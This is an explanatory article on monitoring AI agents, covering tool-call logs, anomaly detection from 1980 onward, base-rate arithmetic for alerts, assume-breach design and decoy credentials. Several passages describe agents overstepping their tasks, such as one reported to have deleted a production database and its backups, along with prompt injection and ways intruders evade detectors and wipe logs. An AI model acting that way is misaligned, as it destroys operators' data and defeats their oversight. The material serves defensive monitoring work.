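# Monitoring AI agents for unusual activity: logs, chat alerts and the assumption of breach

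## Agents, logs and alerts

Monitoring an AI agent means recording what the agent does, comparing the record with normal activity, and notifying someone when the difference looks serious. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool call is a request to an outside function, such as a database query, a shell command or an e-mail. Monitoring has become urgent because agents increasingly change things as well as read them. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

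*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model connected to tools, data sources, memory and a way to plan. People set the goal and the conditions under which the agent starts work. The agent works out the steps, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of the job.

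A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to answer customers' billing questions. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer in a database and replies by e-mail. A session is everything the agent does on one task. A normal session makes 3 to 8 tool calls and reads about 3 customer records. One afternoon, a session makes 212 calls in six minutes, reads 4,000 records and e-mails a file to a domain the agent has never used. Yet reading customer records and sending e-mail are part of the agent's job, and it had permission for every call.

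### One tool call, from instruction to effect

Suppose a customer writes that the company charged her twice in March. The agent software, which engineers often call the harness, combines her ticket, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model can't reach the database directly, so it returns text that names a tool ("look up customer") and an argument (her customer number). The harness turns that text into a request and attaches a credential, a key or token that ties the request to an account with permission. The database checks the credential, runs the query and returns her record. The harness adds the record to the prompt and calls the model again.

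*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows the same loop, in which the agent may fetch data and tools for the model several times before it returns an answer. In the billing case, the loop ends when the mail service sends the e-mail that the model requested.

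Several systems handle these requests along the way, and any of them could keep a record.

| Where | What the record can hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The ticket, the model's output, the tool's name, arguments and result | Any use of the agent's credential outside this software |
| Tool (database, mail service) | The query, the account, the number of records returned, the e-mail's recipient | The ticket and the reason for the call |
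| Cloud account | Which credential opened which service, and when | Much of the content of the request |
| Network | Destination, time and volume of data | The content, if the traffic is encrypted |

All such records together make up a system's telemetry. The ordered, linked record of one session is a trace, and each timed step in it is a span. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system of five agents in which engineers use traces to connect a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or routing decision that produced it. Each agent writes its own log, though, so following a request from one agent to the next requires joining the logs. The support agent's company must do the same across the four rows of the table, because the database has no session number to record unless someone sets up the harness to send one.

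A log entry can also be nearly useless if it leaves out details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query's arguments and the data returned. From that log, the support agent's company could count 212 calls but not tell whether the agent had read three records or four thousand.

Sources disagree about which of these places deserves the most trust. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them as calling for monitoring of the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the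 security vendor Mitiga objects that this list omits identity, meaning the tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. The agent does not write the logs for these. He has a commercial interest, but his point seems right for any company that rents its agent from a supplier, because the supplier holds the agent's trace and the company has only its own database, mail and cloud records.

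Comparing two of these records can also reveal something that neither shows alone. If the database logged a query under the agent's account but the harness logged no matching tool call, something other than the agent probably used the credential. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations without needing the agent itself.

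### Why permitted steps are hard to judge

A permission check tests whether the account behind a request may make it, and a working agent's requests nearly always pass. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, points out that an agent authenticates once and then calls tools on credentials that stay valid for the rest of the session, while the systems that re-check users mid-session rely on human signals such as location and device state. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

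The agent also picks its own steps. A conventional billing program would run the same queries in the same order, so any other query would suggest a fault. An agent may make four calls for one customer and seven for another who asks nearly the same question. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can limit an agent to the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This unpredictability also makes monitoring harder. Monitoring compares new activity with a baseline, which is a description of normal activity. For an agent, the baseline has to be a range, and a range wide enough to cover ordinary variation can also include some harmful activity.

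Six minutes is also little time for a person to notice a message, open a log and work out what it contains. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. At the support agent's rate, an agent could read 80,000 records in two hours.

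### Preventing, detecting and containing

Prevention makes a harmful action impossible or harder. Detection finds the action once it has begun. Containment stops the activity and cuts off the agent's access. NIST's current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), puts safeguards under a function called Protect, finding and analyzing possible attacks under Detect, and acting on a known incident under Respond.

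The support agent's company could prevent the mass reading by letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, and prevent the mailing by allowing replies only to the address on file. It could detect the odd session by counting the records opened, and contain it by ending the session and revoking the credential. The preventive measures look so easy here that detection and containment may seem unnecessary.

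Srikumar and Nguyen respond to the objection that developers should constrain agents instead of watching them. They argue that constraints work only against failures that someone predicted. Even the billing case gives this some support. Customers write from new addresses, hold two accounts, or ask about a spouse's order, and each exception the company allows widens what the agent can do. The objection still has some force, because constraints work even when nobody is on duty to read alerts. Few people in the field propose giving up either constraints or monitoring.

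MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that government and industry speakers at a Washington conference in October 2026 recommended restricting agents' privileges, monitoring their inputs and outputs, and giving staff a way to stop them. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. But a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks, and preferred tight privileges with continuous monitoring.

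If an AI support agent handles a thousand tickets a day and makes three to eight tool calls on each, a person who must approve every call has 3,000 to 8,000 approvals a day. A company without the staff for that will let the agent act without approval and rely on noticing when something goes wrong. Many security teams plan this way for everything they run. They call it "assume breach", which means designing and operating a system as if an attacker or a misbehaving agent were already inside it.

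### Log entry, anomaly, alert, incident

Nelson and colleagues define an event as "any observable occurrence that involves computing assets", which includes both logins and thefts. A log entry records one event. The unusual session leaves at least 212 log entries in the agent software, and hardly any would stand out to someone reading them one at a time.

An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline, whether or not it does harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists places to look for anomalies: the sequence of tool calls, the values of their arguments, the resources the agent touches, and the chain of delegation between agents. The odd session differs from the baseline in the number of calls, the number of records and the destination of its e-mail.

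An alert is an automatic notice that activity met a condition someone chose in advance. Without such a condition, the anomaly sits in the log unseen. If a security engineer had set the threshold at more than 50 customer records in one session, the odd session would have crossed it on its third call, about five seconds in, assuming its reads were evenly spread at about 19 records per call. A person or program would then have had nearly six minutes to stop it. A lower threshold would have given little extra time here and flagged more harmless sessions. False alarms have been a problem in intrusion detection since its early years.

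Nelson and colleagues, following US law, define an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks security policy or the law. They add that people often need to analyse an event further to tell whether it is an incident. If the finance department had asked the agent to prepare a notice to 4,000 customers about a billing error, and the file had gone to a mailing contractor hired that week, the calls and the alert would have been the same, but there would have been no incident.

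Incidents can occur without anomalies, and alerts can be useful for normal activity. An agent that reads three records and mails one of them to the wrong customer has caused an incident with no anomaly in the counts. A company may also want an alert for every refund above a certain sum, even though such refunds are normal.

### Three causes behind the same calls

Suppose the investigator finds that finance asked for nothing and that the harness has a matching tool call for every database query. The matching calls make a stolen credential unlikely, and three explanations remain.

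An outsider may have steered the agent through text it read. The model receives the ticket in the same stream of text as the company's instructions, so a customer, or someone posing as one, can write a ticket that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing e-mail whose text leads a mail-reading agent to download malware.

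A user may have misused the agent. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The deleted logs are among the first things an investigator would ask for, which is a good reason to keep records where the agent cannot write.

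The agent may also have exceeded its task without being asked to. It might have been told to find one duplicate charge, but searched every account for duplicates and sent the results to an outside address it thought was relevant. In a real case in May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

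The tool calls could be identical in all three cases, but earlier in the trace, the instruction to collect 4,000 records is in the ticket in one case, in the user's request in another, and absent in the third. Of the four places in the table, only the agent software normally holds that text. The database's own log may be better evidence of what the agent took, but it is little help in working out why.

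US guidance now builds on the distinction. According to the National Law Review, the October 2026 practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term agencies must use in place of artificial intelligence under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the company's mail server had refused the support agent's file, an uninstructed attempt to send it might have counted as a near-miss.

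MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering a two-part revision of its general incident guide, with one part covering cybersecurity incidents and the other covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The categories are not yet settled. The second part would group a user's misuse with the agent's own errors, while the October definition depends on whether anyone gave the instruction.

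The Mitiga co-founder complains in TechRadar that the October definition serves the laboratories and leaves out cases that matter to victims. He has a point, since 4,000 customers lose the same data whatever the cause. A developer does need to know whether its model departed from instructions unprompted, but nobody can know that two minutes into the odd session, and an alert delayed until then would come too late. The cause matters more for what the company does afterwards. If the instruction came from a ticket, staff need to find every other session that read the same text. If it came from a user, they need to examine that user's account. If nobody gave the agent such an instruction, they have to suspect all its other sessions, because those run on the same model with the same standing instructions.

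## Intrusion detection and false alarms, 1980 to 2010

Security staff searched computer records for unusual sessions long before AI agents existed. In 1980 large computers logged their jobs, mainly so that the owners could charge for them. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed using these accounting records to find people misusing the machine. The company wrote it for a customer that collected such records daily but sent most of its audit reports to data-processing staff rather than security officers.

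James P. Anderson Co. ranked insiders by how hard they would be to catch. A masquerader, who works under another person's account, should be the easiest, because his activity adds to the real user's and may fall at odd hours or involve unusual files. A legitimate user who abuses his own access is harder. Taking thousands of files would show up in the logs, but no statistical test would pick out a clerk who extracted two more records than he needed. The hardest is a clandestine user, who has seized control of the machine and can switch off logging. The company suggested that each major component keep its own log, so that such a user would have to suppress all of them. An AI agent with a valid credential is closest to the legitimate user.

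James P. Anderson Co.'s prototype ran once a day. It grouped sessions that had used the same set of files, and reported a session as an exception if, for example, it lasted much longer than others in its group. The company expected nearly all these exceptions to be harmless, and one that didn't recur could probably be dismissed. The program was meant to give a security officer a manageable number of cases to review.

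### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) put the idea in a general form that doesn't depend on one make of computer or one kind of attack. Its premise is that misusing a system involves using it abnormally. The model's parts fit the hypothetical billing agent quite well.

| Part | Meaning | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whoever acts: a user, or a program acting for one | The agent's account |
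| Object | What the subject acts on | A tool, such as the customer database |
| Audit record | Subject, action, object, any error, resources used, time | Agent, read, customer database, no error, 19 records, 14:02:05 |
| Profile | A statistical description of a subject's normal behaviour towards an object | Mean and spread of tool calls per session |
| Anomaly record | The abnormal event, its time, and the profile it departed from | 212 calls, 14:08, calls-per-session profile |
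| Activity rule | What to do when a record arrives or an anomaly appears | Update the profile; notify the engineer on duty |

When an audit record arrives, the system finds the profiles that match its subject, action and object. It updates each profile's measurement, which may be a count of events, the time between two events or the amount of a resource used, and applies the profile's statistical test. If the value is abnormal, the system writes an anomaly record, and a rule determines whether to notify anyone. Denning described several possible tests, including comparing a value with a fixed limit, checking two measurements together, and estimating the probability that one type of event follows another.

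The 1980 prototype reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. Suppose the agent's last ten sessions made 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 8 tool calls. The mean is 55/10 = 5.5. The squares of the counts add up to 321, so the standard deviation is √(321/10 − 5.5²) = √1.85, or about 1.36. The limits are therefore 5.5 ± 3.5, and sessions with 2 to 9 calls pass. The session with 212 calls fails, at about 152 standard deviations above the mean. A session with 10 calls, perhaps for a customer with a messy account, also fails.

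If the counts followed a normal curve, about 1% of harmless sessions would fail this test. James P. Anderson Co. put the share at 5%, which corresponds to a cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations. Real counts often have a longer tail than the normal curve, so the actual share may be higher than 1%. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality because it holds for any distribution, but it guarantees only that at most 15% will fail.

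Updating the profile can also make later intrusions harder to detect. The 1980 prototype added every session to the history, even one it had just reported as an exception. If the history held 1,000 ordinary sessions with the same mean and spread as the ten above, adding the 212-call session would raise the upper limit from 9 calls to almost 23. An intruder could also increase his activity a little at a time until the system treated it as normal. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) lists this among the weaknesses of detectors that learn what is normal.

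### Known patterns and departures from normal

Denning's method is a form of anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a subject as suspect. The alternative is signature detection, also called misuse detection, in which someone describes undesirable behaviour in advance and the system searches the records for matches.

Signatures detect known attacks quickly, and their alerts are easy to interpret because someone wrote each pattern to catch a particular attack. Signatures miss attacks that nobody has described. A designer can make a signature more general to catch variations, but Axelsson points out that this also increases false alarms. He adds that once a vendor sells a detector, attackers can study its signatures and vary their methods to avoid them.

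A simple signature, such as a limit of 50 customer records per session, would miss an agent that read 49 records in each of 82 sessions, about 4,000 in all. An anomaly test on records read would probably flag all 82 sessions, because agents normally read about 3 records per session. But it would also flag the finance department's bulk notice and miss a single record mailed to the wrong customer. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two methods in 1988, because each can catch some of what the other misses.

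### Short sequences of system calls

Many early anomaly detectors, including IDES from the research institute SRI International, profiled users. A user's profile has to be broad because people change their work habits. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. They recorded the order of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, and ignored the calls' arguments and timing. A system call is to a program roughly what a tool call is to an agent.

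Their method slides a window along the program's calls and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. The worked example looks three calls ahead and starts from this normal sequence:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The calls read, mmap and mmap follow the first "open", and getrlimit, mmap and close follow the second. The database of normal behaviour therefore allows read or getrlimit one place after an open, mmap two places after it, and mmap or close three places after it. The program builds the same kind of list for every other call.

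Suppose a new run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap". Four of its pairs are missing from the database: an open three places after an open, an open two places after a read, an open directly after an open, and a getrlimit two places after an open. A sequence of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

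For the main experiment, Forrest and colleagues used sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. They wrote 112 messages to cover its normal range of behavior. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. New patterns almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Other ordinary programs, such as those that list or transfer files, differed from sendmail's database in roughly 5% to 32% of pairs with a window of six calls. Successful intrusions into sendmail and a printing program produced smaller differences, between 0.3% and 5.3% depending on the attack and the window.

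The experiment couldn't establish a false-alarm rate. Normal messages scored zero because the researchers had added every new pattern from them to the database, and the method had not yet been tried on a working mail server. The researchers also set no threshold for raising an alarm, and choosing one might be hard. When two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, which is a harmless fault, 2.3% of pairs mismatched with the longest window. With that window, one successful attack on sendmail scored only 0.3% and one run of another scored 1.7%, so any threshold that caught both would also have flagged the loop.

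The method also misses attacks that leave the program's calls in their usual order, and it is unlikely to catch an intruder who logs in with someone else's password. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) later collected normal behaviour from a live user environment as well as from artificial tests. The larger obstacle to using the method on AI agents is that it depends on fixed code, in which calls occur at set places. The detectors that researchers built for agents in 2025 and 2026 had a much less regular baseline to learn.

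### The base-rate argument

Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives greatly outnumber true cases. Overlooking how rare the disease is is called the base-rate fallacy, and the same arithmetic applies to alerts.

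The detection rate, P(A|H), is the chance that a harmful session (H) triggers an alert (A). The false-alarm rate, P(A|not H), is the chance that a harmless session triggers one. An engineer who receives an alert wants to know the detector's precision, P(H|A), which is the chance that the session that triggered it is harmful.

The share of all sessions that are both harmful and flagged is P(H) × P(A|H). The share that are harmless and flagged is P(not H) × P(A|not H). Every alert belongs to one group or the other, so Bayes' rule gives:

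P(H|A) = P(H) × P(A|H) / [P(H) × P(A|H) + P(not H) × P(A|not H)]

Suppose that 10 of the billing agent's next 100,000 sessions are harmful, and that the detector catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990). Precision is 9.5/1,009.4, or about 0.9%. At a thousand tickets a day, the engineers would get about ten alerts a day, with a real one among them every ten or eleven days.

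A perfect detection rate would hardly help. It would add half a true alert and bring precision to about 1%. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

For an alert to be as likely true as false, there must be as many true alarms as false ones. That requires a false-alarm rate of 9.5/99,990, or about 0.0095%, which is about one false alarm in every 10,500 harmless sessions. The mean-and-standard-deviation test above has a false-alarm rate of 1%, about a hundred times too high.

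Axelsson considered a similar case, a small office with a few dozen computers that had a million audit records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so the chance that any one record belonged to an intrusion was 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. With 70% detection and the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real.

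Axelsson argued that people stop checking alarms when nearly all of them are false, even if they get only ten a day and have time to check each one. He took 50% false alarms as the most an operator might tolerate. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people supervising power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm before half its alerts are false. This is the least well-supported step in his argument, although security analysts have continued to complain of alert overload.

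The base rate is also an assumption, as Axelsson acknowledges, and so is the unit the detector tests. If the billing company tested each tool call separately at the same 1% false-alarm rate, 100,000 sessions of about 5.5 calls each would produce 5,500 false alerts instead of 1,000. But a long harmful session would have many chances to trigger an alert. Axelsson says his scenario suits brief attacks better than those by a masquerader who uses a stolen account for days.

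Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. Some detectors, including all those he classed as anomaly-based, had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to the requirement, but the evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen before. A statistical model of system calls also came close in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999), which tested it mostly on traces from working systems. Axelsson concluded that nobody had yet shown whether detectors could meet the requirement.

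### Good results in papers, few systems in use

A decade later, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why machine learning did well in so many research papers on network intrusion yet rarely ran in real networks. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

They first argue that these systems are better at recognising things similar to their examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the examples cover everything normal. The examples rarely do, because the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications in ordinary network traffic can all change greatly within hours for innocent reasons.

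Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation. A false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a customer ignores a bad recommendation from an online bookshop.

Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what the analyst needs to know. An alert such as "This session made 152 standard deviations more calls than average" doesn't show whether there has been an attack, which depends on what the organisation permits and what the user was trying to do. An agent's trace can supply some of that context, but someone has to read it.

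Finally, researchers had trouble testing their detectors realistically. Organisations seldom release their network traffic because it contains private data, so many papers relied on the simulated DARPA traffic from the late 1990s. A low false-alarm rate on that data is weak evidence about a live network, where normal activity is more varied and attackers adapt to the detector. Of the points raised, this one probably explains most directly why the published results looked so good.

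### Raising precision

Anomaly detection may still be useful despite these problems. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow, well-understood target. A Stanford lecture that draws on their work lists related remedies: measuring activity over suitable intervals, processing alerts before anyone sees them, and giving the analyst context that speeds up the inspection.

Monitoring only the sessions most likely to be harmful raises the base rate. Suppose that only 500 of the billing agent's 100,000 sessions send e-mail to a new domain, and that all 10 harmful sessions are among them. The same detector, applied only to those 500, gives 9.5 true alerts and 4.9 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 66%. However, it would miss any harmful session that doesn't send e-mail to a new domain.

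Combining signals can have a similar effect. If two detectors each catch 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to fire gives about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. But errors are seldom independent. A legitimate bulk job, for example, makes many calls and reads many records, so it can trigger a detector for each. If the second detector wrongly flags 20% of the harmless sessions that the first one flagged, 200 false alerts remain and precision is only about 4%. It therefore helps to choose signals whose errors have different causes, such as the number of records read and the age of the destination domain.

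Signals can also accumulate over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting is suitable for detecting an intruder who returns over several weeks, but poorly suited to the billing agent, whose odd session lasted six minutes.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as true ones. In practice, this could simply mean noticing that half of last month's false alerts came from one scheduled mailing and giving that mailing its own profile.

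A simple first filter can leave few enough sessions for a person to read closely. At ten minutes per session, reading all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours, but reading the thousand or so that the filter flags would take only about 170. This review can be much more careful than the filter, and it starts from a base rate of 0.9% instead of 0.01%. However, it can't catch harmful sessions that the filter missed. James P. Anderson Co. had suggested that a security officer's cases include some users picked at random. That would help if the filter were missing something common, but with one harmful session in 10,000, a random check of a few dozen will almost never find one.

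## Assuming the intruder is already inside, from 2010 on

In 2010, researchers were asking why anomaly detectors so rarely worked outside the laboratory. Meanwhile, companies that investigated break-ins were finding intruders who had gone unnoticed for years. *M-Trends* (2010) describes cases that one of these companies, Mandiant, investigated at US government bodies, defence contractors and businesses. Mandiant ran the malware it had found through the security software that most organisations used, and the software recognised only 24% of it. The intruders mostly used valid credentials to move between machines, so their logins looked like those of staff. Most victims first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation, usually law enforcement.

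Mandiant concluded that conventional defences didn't work against these groups. But it sold investigations to the victims of breaches, and it saw only organisations whose defences had already failed. Its cases show that skilled intruders could get past ordinary defences, but not how often those defences had kept them out.

### From the NSA to zero trust

On 16 December 2010, according to eWeek, Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency spoke at a security forum during the uproar over WikiLeaks' release of US diplomatic cables. Plunkett headed the directorate that protects national security information. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Fox News quotes her as saying. In the longer version that Securosis printed, she added that the agency had to assume none of its components were safe. According to Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks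 compromised*, the agency was responding by standardising its systems, auditing them constantly and developing sensors.

Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote the next day that the NSA's assumption wasn't exactly a revelation, because good security had always had several layers. He was right that the idea wasn't new, since James P. Anderson Co. had planned for a user in full control of the machine thirty years earlier. But it was unusual for the NSA to talk this way in public about its most sensitive networks.

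In November 2014 Microsoft announced an "Assume Breach" strategy for its cloud services, built around a Red Team of specialists who attack the company's own systems. A separate Blue Team defends them, and both teams work full-time. Microsoft says the attacks use real adversaries' methods against live production systems. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, says the exercises should develop incident response, continuous monitoring, forensics (working out afterwards what an intruder did) and recovery.

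Live exercises avoid one problem Sommer and Paxson described, because the attacks take place among real activity instead of simulated traffic. But the exercises still measure detection only for attacks the Red Team thought of.

A company that assumes an intruder is on its network has no reason to trust a request just because it comes from inside. Zero trust design follows from this. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, 2020), a NIST guide, advises organisations to protect resources such as data, services and accounts instead of network segments. Remote staff, employees' own devices and cloud services had already left many organisations without a clear boundary to defend. The guide defines the design abstractly, and NIST later worked with 24 outside collaborators to build 19 examples from commercial products.

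In a zero-trust system, a component called the policy engine decides whether to grant access. According to SecurityWeek, an engine can evaluate each request on its own, which is fast but may miss an attack that stays within a user's allowed role. An engine that also checks the user's recent requests is more likely to detect a stolen credential. For the hypothetical billing agent, the simpler engine would approve all 212 calls, while the engine that checks recent requests could refuse the call that took the session past 50 records. The engine is itself an attractive target, so someone has to monitor it too.

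### One visible step

The argument for assuming breach is that prevention has to work everywhere, whereas detecting an intruder once is enough if it happens before the harm is complete.

Suppose a company has 100 ways in, counting accounts, servers and suppliers, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping intruders out for a year. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If an intruder who gets in needs ten more steps to reach the data, and each step independently has a 20% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

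Real intrusions take many steps. The intruders in Mandiant's early cases stole credentials, installed tools, accessed about 40 systems on average, and gathered files on one server before sending them out. Yet the company's *M-Trends* for 2012 reports that only 6% of the victims in its 2011 cases discovered the breach themselves. The steps weren't independent, because the attackers used valid credentials in every case, and a valid credential makes many steps look normal at once. In the extreme case, where one disguise hides all ten steps or none, the chance of detection stays at 20%.

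Checking more steps also produces more false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, nearly 10% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one false alarm. For the billing agent, that is about 96 sessions a day.

Even a prompt, correct alert doesn't help much if the act can't be undone. Nobody can recall an e-mail containing 4,000 customer records. A company can restore a deleted database, but only from a backup that the intruder couldn't reach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes ransomware groups that look for backups and destroy them before demanding payment, and the PocketOS agent deleted its company's backups along with the database.

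Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. The damage may come later, since the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, and the second group can use them when it likes. But defenders can no longer count on a few hours in which only the less dangerous group has access.

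Kutscher therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent. This advice is hard to reconcile with Axelsson's argument, since routine alerts are usually the most numerous and the least likely to be serious. It seems workable mainly where software can disconnect the affected machine without waiting for a person.

Detection also depends on complete and accurate logs. Mandiant's 2026 report describes intruders who clear system logs and disguise changes to files. Others work from routers and similar devices that keep few logs. An intruder can also stay longer than the logs are kept. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days. An investigator who arrived on day 393 would have no record of the first 303 days and would probably not know how the intruder got in. Mandiant adds that a company unable to show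 what an intruder took may have to tell its customers to assume the worst.

### What changes in practice

A company that expects its defences to fail has to work out how much an intruder could reach. The billing agent's credential could open every customer record, so one bad session could expose all of them. A hard limit of 50 records per session would have reduced the loss from 4,000 records to 50, even if no one on duty had noticed. Mandiant similarly recommends that human administrators' special privileges expire after a set time.

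Logs belong on a system that neither the agent nor an intruder controls. Mandiant recommends forwarding each entry to a central store immediately, so that wiping the original machine doesn't destroy the evidence. For the billing agent, the store should accept new entries from the agent's software but refuse requests to change or delete old ones. An intruder could still stop the software from sending anything, so Mandiant also recommends an alert when logs end unexpectedly. An idle agent sends nothing either, so for that alert to work, the software needs to send a short "still running" entry every minute or so.

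Security teams also search for intruders who have not triggered an alert, a practice called threat hunting. In 2009 a large defence contractor knew it had a problem but not how big it was. Mandiant searched its network of more than 50,000 systems for traces of known attackers and found more than 10 compromised machines within 24 hours, and eventually more than 150. One hidden program was set to stay inactive for more than a year, during which it would have produced no network traffic to trigger an alert.

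Searching for known malware isn't enough, though. In the 2011 cases, only 54% of compromised systems contained any malware, and at one technology company only 12 of 63 did. Investigators found the others through leftover scripts, fragments of deleted files and records of remote sessions.

Mandiant's 2026 report suggests ranking authorised activity by how common it is and examining the outliers. The billing company could sort the domains its agent had e-mailed in the past month by number of messages and check the twenty with the fewest. This is much more likely to find an unusual session than reading a few dozen sessions at random.

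Responding to an intrusion needs practice because the obvious reaction can be wrong. A medium-sized defence contractor received a list of more than 100 possibly compromised machines, wiped them and thought it had finished, but Mandiant found 20 more. By removing machines one by one, the company had shown the attackers which of their tools it knew about. At another contractor, the attackers installed new tools within two days. Mandiant therefore advised learning the full extent of an intrusion before acting.

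That advice makes sense when a patient intruder has been inside for two years, but the billing company would have lost all 4,000 records if it had spent six minutes learning more. Staff can use a rehearsal to decide in advance when to wait and when to stop a session at once.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken, is a fake key, password or record with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious.

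To plant a decoy key, an engineer at the billing company creates a key in the cloud account and gives it no permissions, so that a thief gains nothing from it. She gives it a believable name, such as "billing-backup", and leaves it in a configuration file that no program needs. She makes sure the cloud service logs every attempt to use the key, including refused ones. Then she writes a rule that looks for the key's identifier in that log and alerts the engineer on duty at once. Finally, she tries the key herself to check that the alert arrives. If she plants a different key in each place and keeps a list of where each one is, the alert will also show which file the intruder read.

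The alert should go off only when someone uses the decoy key, because reading it may be innocent. An agent looking for a setting might open every file in a folder, including the one with the decoy. Trying the key would be a further and much odder step.

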